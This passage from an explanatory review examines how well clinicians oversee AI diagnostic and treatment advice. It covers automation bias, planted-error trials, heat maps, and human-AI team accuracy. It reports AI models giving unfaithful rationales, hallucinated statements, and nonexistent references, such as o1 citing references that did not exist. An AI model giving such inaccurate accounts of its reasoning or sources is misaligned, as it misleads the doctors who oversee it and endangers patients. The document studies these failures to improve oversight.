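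Interpretation is harder to check. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had three models judge how far readers could trust 97 clinical trials from one review of mental health programmes. The models answered a standard set of questions about each trial, such as whether staff could have known which group the next patient would join, and explained their answers. When the researchers reduced the grades to two, GPT-5's overall verdicts all agreed with those of the human reviewers. But the trial reports supported only 64.3% of its individual answers and explanations, and the figure was between 60% and 65% across the three models.

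Ashoo cites this result as a sign of how much checking doctors would have to do, but it comes from grading research papers, not from advice about patients. The true level of support is probably higher than measured. GPT-5, which was also the judge, was given only five short passages for each claim, chosen by a keyword search. It found less support when given fewer passages, so some of the "unsupported" claims may have had support in parts of the report it wasn't given. And some criticisms of a trial concern what the report leaves out, so there may be no passage to quote.

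In one of the study's side experiments, the researchers set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible. Its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7%, and its evidence support fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. Reasoning clearly improved this model's answers, although Xu's smaller models had done about as well without it.

No software can yet do the last level of checking, which is deciding whether the conclusion is right for the patient. Ashoo points out that to check it properly, a doctor may have to read the studies, weigh them and reach a conclusion independently, and asks what work the AI has then saved. Software can save some work by doing some of the earlier checking. It can confirm that a quotation is genuine, and Liang and colleagues suggest that experts look mainly at the claims for which software finds no support. That would leave doctors more time for the patient's side of the question, which they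 know best.

### What a doctor can learn from an unfaithful rationale

Xu and colleagues call a rationale decorative if the model didn't use it to reach its answer, but note that it can still help a reader check the answer. Its claims are true or false whether or not the model used them. Jiang, Peng and colleagues relied on the same idea when they counted factual errors without asking whether the model had used the steps that contained them.

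Suppose the AI writes that the 52-year-old woman has never had a clot and advises against a scan, but her notes record the clot in her leg six years ago. The doctor can see that the AI is wrong and that her earlier clot makes a lung clot more likely. That is reason enough to reconsider the advice, whether the mistake led to the advice or the model added it afterwards.

The doctor can also run a small perturbation test by correcting the mistake and asking again. If the AI now recommends a scan, the earlier clot probably affected its advice. If it gives the same advice with a different reason, the first reason wasn't its basis, or at least not the only one. Either way, the decision should rest on the doctor's own assessment, because one repeated question is weak evidence about how a model works.

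Looking for what the rationale leaves out is just as important as checking what it states. If the AI has followed a referral letter that suggested anxiety, it may write that the woman's chest X-ray is clear and her heart tracing is normal. Both statements are true, so checking them won't reveal the problem. The doctor will find it only by starting from the patient and looking for findings the rationale omits, beginning with her earlier clot.

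An unfaithful rationale is much less useful for repairing the system. The physician in Davis's demonstration could trace a wrong diagnosis to rule 184, add the missing rule and expect MYCIN to handle similar patients correctly. A false sentence in a language model's rationale doesn't show developers what to change, and correcting it for one patient may not improve the advice for the next. Experts will learn more about what a model's advice depends on by giving it pairs of cases that differ in one important finding.

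How much people gain from checking the claims also depends on what they know. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to questions that patients had posted online. For medical accuracy, the physicians gave an average of 4.0 out of 5 to ChatGPT-5, 3.7 to Claude and 3.5 to Gemini. The laypeople found all three about equally trustworthy.

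## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

Oversight protects patients only if clinicians notice when the AI's advice is wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. Researchers usually test this by giving clinicians cases with known answers, making some of the AI's advice wrong on purpose, and measuring how much the clinicians' accuracy drops.

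### When the explanation gives the error away

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was an online vignette study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

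The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. A biased model might, for example, predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one X-ray on which the map highlighted bones, which become less dense with age, instead of the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

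By themselves, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Tossing a coin for each diagnosis would give 50% accuracy, so the biased predictions erased about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist. The heat maps recovered about 2 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 7 points better, and even a 7-point gain would have left more than a third of the loss.

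Jabbour told The Hospitalist that this was surprising because the maps pointed entirely to areas unrelated to the disease. But clinicians would recognize a highlighted collarbone as a warning only if they knew that the map shows what drove the prediction. Those with more experience of such maps might have done better. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered a web survey with no patient at risk. The result supports the objection by Ghassemi and colleagues that heat maps are poor protection against a faulty model. It is weaker evidence about explanations in words, which a doctor can compare with the patient's notes.

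### Trained doctors and planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested written advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in *NEJM AI* (April 2026). The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

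*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the doctors had never received one and could have noticed this by checking the case.

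The doctors given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. The score therefore isn't the share of patients diagnosed correctly, and a single bad suggestion could lose a doctor points in several places.

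Doctors offered flawed suggestions made the right disease their first choice 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors without them. Both figures include the three unaltered cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors offered flawed suggestions still chose the right disease in about 62% of the altered cases. Some of them presumably caught the error, and others never opened the suggestion.

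The trial had no group without AI. Good suggestions probably raised one group's score while bad ones lowered the other's, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how the misled doctors would have done without AI. Everyone had also taken the training course, so the trial can't show what the training achieved or support Ashoo's claim that it made no difference. That would take a comparison group of untrained doctors. A later trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, did include a group that didn't see the signals.

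Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source. If a colleague had suggested ALS, some doctors would probably have followed that too. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this reply. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, they found that wrong diagnostic advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist.

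Qazi and colleagues never compared an AI's bad advice with a person's, so "automation bias" may be too narrow a name for what they measured. The errors are no less dangerous, though, because a widely used model can give the same wrong suggestion to thousands of doctors, far more than a mistaken colleague would mislead.

Experience seems to help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,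 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This study again compared good advice with bad and had no unaided group.

### Noticing that a whole system has failed

A hospital also needs to know when an AI system has stopped working, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the hospital's patients. Schlicker and colleagues simulated this with an AI that got steadily worse. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and judged each one normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

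The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But they had edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, then on six, five and none of the next three sets of ten.

| Recordings | AI right | Participants right after seeing its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | more than 60%, but less than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | more than 50%, but less than unaided |
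| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, also less than unaided |

The participants did worse than the AI when it was good. When it was bad, they corrected some of its errors but would have done better without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, though 18 reported a decline when asked directly about changes in the system. The AI was always wrong at the end, so anyone who realised this could have got every recording right by choosing the opposite answer.

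At first, the doctors had little evidence that the AI was wrong. They received no feedback, so their main clue was how often they and the AI disagreed. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of recordings, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on about 3 recordings in ten (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30). When the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they disagree on 4 or 5 in ten, an increase that could easily be chance. In the last ten recordings, they would disagree on 7 or 8, which is much harder to overlook. As a further sign that something was wrong, the researchers had also paired each of those last sounds with a picture of a different recording.

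Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help, so they had half of the participants judge each recording before seeing the AI's advice, after which they could change their answer. This group did no better overall than the other, and did worse on the last ten recordings (52% compared with 65%). The size of that gap is uncertain because each group had 24 people.

The results within the group are clearer. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong at the end, so it differed from a participant's answer only when the participant was right. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct answer they had already recorded.

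The mismatched pictures may also have confused people, and the researchers can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the advice. But the same group's unaided judgements of the same pictures showed no clear decline across the experiment, so the advice probably caused most of the harm. Real failures may be harder to detect, because few systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, but a doctor at the bedside can also check the advice by examining the patient.

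### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors sometimes find out how their patients fared, which ought to make a faulty system easier to recognise. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two experiments in which 223 people who said they were doctors treated an invented disease with an invented drug and learned the outcome after every decision. Each saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other half barely sensitive, but the labels meant nothing, because patients in both groups were equally likely to recover. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

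| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rating, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Drug's rating, "barely sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

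In the first experiment, many patients went without a drug that would have helped them. In the second, the drug had no effect, but the doctors thought it worked moderately well, and better in the patients the AI had picked out.

The doctors also shaped the evidence they saw by acting on the labels. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated. Roughly 19 patients in that group would have recovered, compared with 14 in the other group. A doctor who only counted recoveries would think the AI had been right, although the difference came entirely from the doctor's prescribing.

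This explains the second experiment less well. About 21 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the doctor did. The average doctor left 19 of the "barely sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, which is good evidence that patients didn't need the drug.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the AI may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Most doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But this justifies the doctors' prescriptions better than their beliefs about the drug, because they could have followed the labels and still reported, when asked, that the drug had made no difference.

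In two earlier experiments, the researchers found the same pattern in ordinary internet users, who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. This further supports the reply to Qazi and colleagues, since people may give too much weight to any label that looks official.

### Finding false statements in an answer

A clinician who follows bad advice hasn't necessarily missed the error, because they may have noticed something odd and decided to trust the AI anyway. According to Ashoo, a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether junior clinicians in simulated consultations could identify hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection did not improve when the stakes for the patient were higher.

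At that rate, a clinician would miss all three hallucinations in an answer about 60% of the time (0.842 × 0.842 × 0.842), if each is equally hard to find. Experienced doctors may well find more, and GPT-4o is an old model. Some hallucinations also matter little to the treatment, so missing one doesn't always harm the patient.

Doctors need to check an answer even when they are satisfied with it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five doctors at an Israeli hospital question three AI systems about real dilemmas involving their patients and rate the answers. The systems were GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. For a new set of dilemmas, the doctors rated answers that researchers had obtained from the same systems, mixed with answers that a person had written, without knowing which answers were the person's.

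The doctors gave the AI answers a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages. Their satisfaction was only weakly related to the quality of the references. By the paper's count, 65% of o1's references didn't exist, while all of OpenEvidence's did, but the doctors weren't noticeably happier with OpenEvidence.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in the second stage the doctors couldn't tell which answers came from a machine. They may not have looked up the references, and none of the eight questions they answered was about references. They did rate the human-written answers, which had only real references, slightly higher for reliability and clarity. The study is a good reason not to use doctors' ratings as proof that a system is accurate. But it had only five raters and didn't measure whether the medical advice was correct, so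 it is weak evidence about whether doctors recognise dangerous advice.

### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

In the heart-sound experiment, clinicians who made their own judgement first didn't resist bad advice better, and some abandoned correct answers they had reached before seeing the advice. Anchoring, a common explanation for following bad advice, doesn't account for these reversals. It means starting from an answer one has seen and adjusting too little, so judging first should have helped if anchoring were the main problem. Anchoring may still matter when a doctor reads a language model's diagnosis before thinking about the case.

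Low confidence in one's own judgement fits the results better. On average, the participants rated their skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 and believed that the AI was 96% accurate. Suppose again that a doctor is right 75% of the time. If the AI is actually right 96% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in about eight of every nine disagreements (0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24, compared with 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03 for the doctor), so it makes sense to defer. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, the doctor is right in two of every three disagreements (0.30 compared with 0.15), and deferring leads to more errors than the doctor would make alone.

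A careful doctor can therefore be misled by an outdated accuracy figure. The participants also became less confident during the experiment, even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's advice on each recording, although their unaided accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their caution is justified, because trust in the AI fell about as much in the end (from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5) as confidence in the final answers did (from 3.39 to 3.04).

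If low confidence is the cause, experts should resist bad advice more than novices do. Dratsch's radiologists fit this prediction. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* similarly contrasts its own participants, mostly nurses, with dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues. The nurses and other participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement, and more on correct advice than on wrong advice. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, perhaps because few of the participants had much.

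In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when they had the AI's advice, but their confidence didn't depend on whether that advice was right.

Missing information probably explains most of the result in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, where the label was almost the only thing the doctors knew about a patient. It matters for heart sounds too, since the participants couldn't examine anyone or take a history. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. However, having the information didn't always protect clinicians from the AI's errors. Jabbour's clinicians had the history, laboratory results and X-ray, and Qazi's doctors could see the antibody result that contradicted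 ALS.

Time pressure has the least support as an explanation so far, mainly because none of these experiments varied it. In Qazi's experiment, the doctors given bad advice and those given good advice both had about 12 minutes per case, so the time limit alone can't explain the difference between them. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, and most still missed the decline, so clinicians can fail to notice errors even when they aren't rushed. Schlicker and colleagues expect real workloads to make the problem worse, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

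These explanations call for different remedies. If clinicians lack information, the hospital can give them more of it. If they defer because they believe an old accuracy figure, someone has to keep that figure up to date, and a single doctor sees too few cases to do it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor the system's results across many patients.

### How much harm follows in practice

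Planted-error studies show what can happen when the advice is wrong, but not how often patients come to harm, because the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. Half of the AI's predictions in Jabbour's study came from a biased model. Half of the suggestions given to one group in Qazi's study contained errors, and the AI for heart sounds was wrong on 20 of 40 recordings.

Jabbour's results show how much this choice matters. The accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. If a share *p* of the predictions is biased, and clinicians respond to each kind as they did in the study, the average change is:

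2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p

The average change in accuracy is zero when *p* is about 20%. Accuracy would fall by 4.2 points on average if half of the patients had biased predictions, and rise by 2.2 points if 5% did, although the patients with biased predictions would be just as badly off in either case.

Clinicians may catch even fewer errors in practice than in experiments if they see errors so rarely that they stop looking for them. Study participants may also be more suspicious than usual because they expect a test, or less careful because their mistakes won't harm a patient.

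Planted errors also differ from the ones that systems make. A real system may go wrong mostly on difficult cases, which the doctor might have got wrong anyway, so its bad advice does little extra harm. A researcher can plant an error in a case that most doctors would have solved. But a real error can be much subtler than a diagnosis of ALS based on a test that nobody did.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, a reader study, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. When they rejected a recommendation that conflicted with their own diagnosis, they were right only 32% of the time. In that setting, clinicians who deferred to the AI were usually right to do so.

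An error may not reach the patient even if a clinician accepts it. The woman with myasthenia gravis would probably have more tests before anyone told her she had ALS, and a neurologist might recognise her symptoms. An error in an urgent decision, such as sending home someone with a lung clot, leaves much less time to correct it. To find out how often errors reach patients, researchers have to track what happens to the AI's advice in working clinics, including how much harmful advice ends up in patients' records.

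## Whether clinician and AI together decide better than either alone

Clinicians who follow some of an AI's wrong advice may still do better with it than without it, if its good advice helps them more often. They may also do worse than the AI would have done alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or paid online workers, and only some tasks were medical.

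Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" to mean that people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" to mean that they also do better than AI alone. To compare experiments that measured success in different ways, the researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. In an experiment with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be about 6 points and 2 points.

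Results varied widely around these averages. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both members, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns in experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
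| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. More than 95% of the systems depended on that judgment, because a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference on average.

Teams did worse than their better member by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. Few experiments involved creating anything, so the 0.19 could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

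### One set of results, two conclusions

Suppose a doctor and an AI separately judge whether 100 scans show a clot.

| | Scans |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

Working alone, the doctor is right on 70 scans and the AI on 80. If the doctor then sees the AI's answers and keeps every answer on which they agree, the total depends only on how the doctor settles the 30 disagreements. Tossing a coin for each would get about 15 of them right. Added to the 60 scans that both got right, that makes a total of about 75.

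With AI help, the doctor's accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, still below the 80% the AI achieved alone. Neither comparison shows that the doctor couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. The two disagreed on 30 of 100 cases, and the doctor settled only 15 of those correctly, no better than guessing. Settling 20 correctly would have matched the AI alone, and settling all 30 correctly would have raised accuracy to 90%.

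When a question has only two possible answers, a doctor and an AI that settled their disagreements by coin toss would, on average, score halfway between their individual accuracies. So if the AI is more accurate than the doctors who use it, an improvement over unaided doctors is weak evidence that they can recognise its errors. For the hotel reviews, halfway would have been 64%. People with the AI's help scored 69%, so they showed some judgement, but not enough to beat the AI.

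Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparing teams with unaided people where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The stricter comparison is with the person or the AI alone, whichever scores higher, and it also underlies the break-even condition for review. It is slightly unfair to teams because, even if a doctor and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the team has to match that score.

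Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten papers included any such feedback.

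Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, teams that received feedback outperformed their better member by 0.30, while teams without feedback fell short by 0.31. Explanations may therefore mainly help people who can find out whether they were right to believe them. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the true effect for those could be slightly negative. None of the studies varied the feedback itself, so another difference between them may explain the gap. Doctors also get poorer feedback than people in a laboratory, since they may never hear what happened to a patient they sent home. Even when they learned every outcome, the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues misjudged the drug.

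A later meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 clinical studies. Clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. They correctly cleared 87% of people who didn't have cancer with AI and 82% without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. These figures measure only augmentation, the difference AI makes to clinicians' performance, because they don't include AI working alone.

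### Diagnosis and treatment with GPT-4

Two randomised trials made both comparisons with the same language model. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, and the others had only their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned them in training. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, much as in Qazi's trial.

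The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and its estimated lead over the doctors without it was 16 points. Access to GPT-4 therefore barely raised the doctors' scores, though it could have raised them considerably.

The trial was small, and the effect of access to GPT-4 could be from 4 points worse to 8 points better. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4's own score came from only 18 answers, three for each case, and its lead could be as small as 2 points or as large as 30. Omitted findings earned no points, which gives a model that writes out everything relevant an advantage over a doctor who is short of time and leaves out the obvious. The lead therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 would correctly diagnose 16 more patients in every 100.

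Goh and colleagues think prompting may explain why the doctors didn't benefit. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, and five of the 25 doctors with access had never used a language model. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial tested none of these explanations, but it led to a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, which used a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate.

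The second trial tested management decisions, meaning what to do for the patient. Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five cases and revealed the information in stages. Management decisions often have no single right answer. When a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, for example, the doctor might order a biopsy immediately if the patient is unlikely to come back, or only repeat the scan if the patient has a short time to live.

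| | Usual resources | With GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, after statistical adjustment (plausible range 2.7 to 10.2). They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial found augmentation but no synergy.

Language models may help doctors about as much with diagnosis as with treatment, despite the trials' different results. The 6.5-point gain in the management trial lies within the diagnosis trial's range of −4 to 8 points. The management trial also included some questions about diagnosis, and doctors with GPT-4 gained even more on those, 12.1 points.

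The trials differ more clearly in how close the doctors came to GPT-4's own score, which they nearly matched in the management trial but stayed far below in the diagnosis trial. Perhaps doctors accept an addition more easily than a contradiction. They can add GPT-4's suggestion of an early follow-up visit to a treatment plan without giving anything up, but they have to abandon a favourite diagnosis to accept a different one. That would fit the meta-analysis, where teams did better at creating things than at choosing between options.

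The scoring probably helped too, since it rewarded good suggestions and didn't penalise bad ones. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 to 3.7 points. Graders found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. The extra suggestions therefore apparently added little risk of severe harm, but it is less certain that they would have helped patients much.

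Doctors with GPT-4 also spent almost two minutes longer on each management case. The researchers wonder whether using it simply made them pause to think, and propose comparing them with doctors who have to stop and reconsider without AI. After adjusting for time, the benefit was still 5.4 points, so the extra time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

### Changing an answer already given

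Doctors in another experiment were quite willing to change their minds, which makes stubbornness a less likely explanation for the result of the diagnosis trial. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about chest pain and its treatment. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4 and could revise their choice. For the first two questions they read a prepared GPT-4 response, and for the other two they asked GPT-4 their own questions.

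Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the improvement came from the first question, which only 12% of the doctors had initially answered correctly. The correct answer was a full dose of aspirin and referral to an emergency department, but most had chosen an urgent stress test within two or three days.

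The trial shows that doctors will follow good advice, but it is weaker evidence that AI improves their decisions. Every doctor received the advice, so the trial can't show how many would have corrected themselves on a second look without it. It also used only one patient. GPT-4, which could only read text at the time, received a written note of a subtle change in the heart tracing that the doctors had to spot for themselves. The researchers doubt this mattered, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without that finding.

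When the researchers repeated the case in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Most of the doctors had started with that answer, so this advice would have confirmed their mistake.

### How radiologists combine their own view with the AI's

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how well 227 radiologists weighed an AI's advice against their own judgement when reading chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference standard.

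The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved 18% closer to them but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the AI's estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

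Extra information should never hurt someone who weighs it correctly, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes in combining it. Agarwal and colleagues describe the process with a formula that amounts to this:

final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the AI gives such an estimate for patients with the condition than for patients without it. A person who gives this evidence its full weight has a *b* of 1. The radiologists' *b* was below 1, so they gave the AI's estimate too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own estimate, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

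In an invented example, 20% of patients have a certain condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI estimates one patient's probability at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. This is four times the usual odds, so the AI's evidence for the condition has a strength of 4. The radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow on the X-ray, decided it was probably harmless, and put the probability at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the AI is responding to that same shadow, its estimate adds no new information, and the radiologist's estimate should stay at 10%.

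A radiologist who treats the AI's output as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 31%. One who also gives it only half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies them by 2, the square root of 4, and gets 18%. If this second radiologist orders more tests whenever the probability exceeds 15%, the AI has caused unnecessary tests despite being given too little weight. People can therefore underuse an AI on average and still follow it when they shouldn't.

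The radiologists knew things that the AI didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' unaided ones would have scored 0.88. But as long as radiologists combine the AI's estimates with their own so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. This result is the experimental basis for the divided roles that Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, has proposed with Topol. The AI was an older image classifier that gave only probabilities, so the best division could differ for a newer system that also reads the clinical history.

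Another way around the problem is to have a program combine people's diagnoses with those of AI models. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because the two made different errors. A person who takes an AI's advice doesn't usually outperform both in this way. Combining diagnoses doesn't save experts time, because they still have to make their own.

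### Who gains most

Inexperienced clinicians have the most to gain from a good AI. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, with 12 doctors in China and the cases of 161 patients with suspected stroke. The doctors either chose a treatment (a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot, or standard medical treatment) or concluded that the patient hadn't had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. A system based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 advised them on some of the cases. Overall, their choices matched the hospital team's final decision 73.1% of the time without advice and 88.6% with it.

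| Doctors | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, other specialties | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Senior, other specialties | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| Junior stroke specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The most expert specialists showed no clear improvement, probably because they were already doing well, but the study included only two of them. In a separate set of older cases, the system alone was right 83.0% of the time, close to the final accuracy of all three groups in the table. These doctors may have adopted most of its answers. That would have worked well here, but it would leave patients with little protection when the system is wrong.

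The overall percentages don't show which patients benefited. Standard medical treatment was the right choice for about 70% of patients, so a doctor who chose it every time would have been right almost as often as the average unaided doctor, while denying a clot-removing treatment to everyone who needed one. The paper also states that only one doctor assessed each case, which would give 161 decisions, but its margin of error is much too small for that number and would fit about 1,900, or 12 per case.

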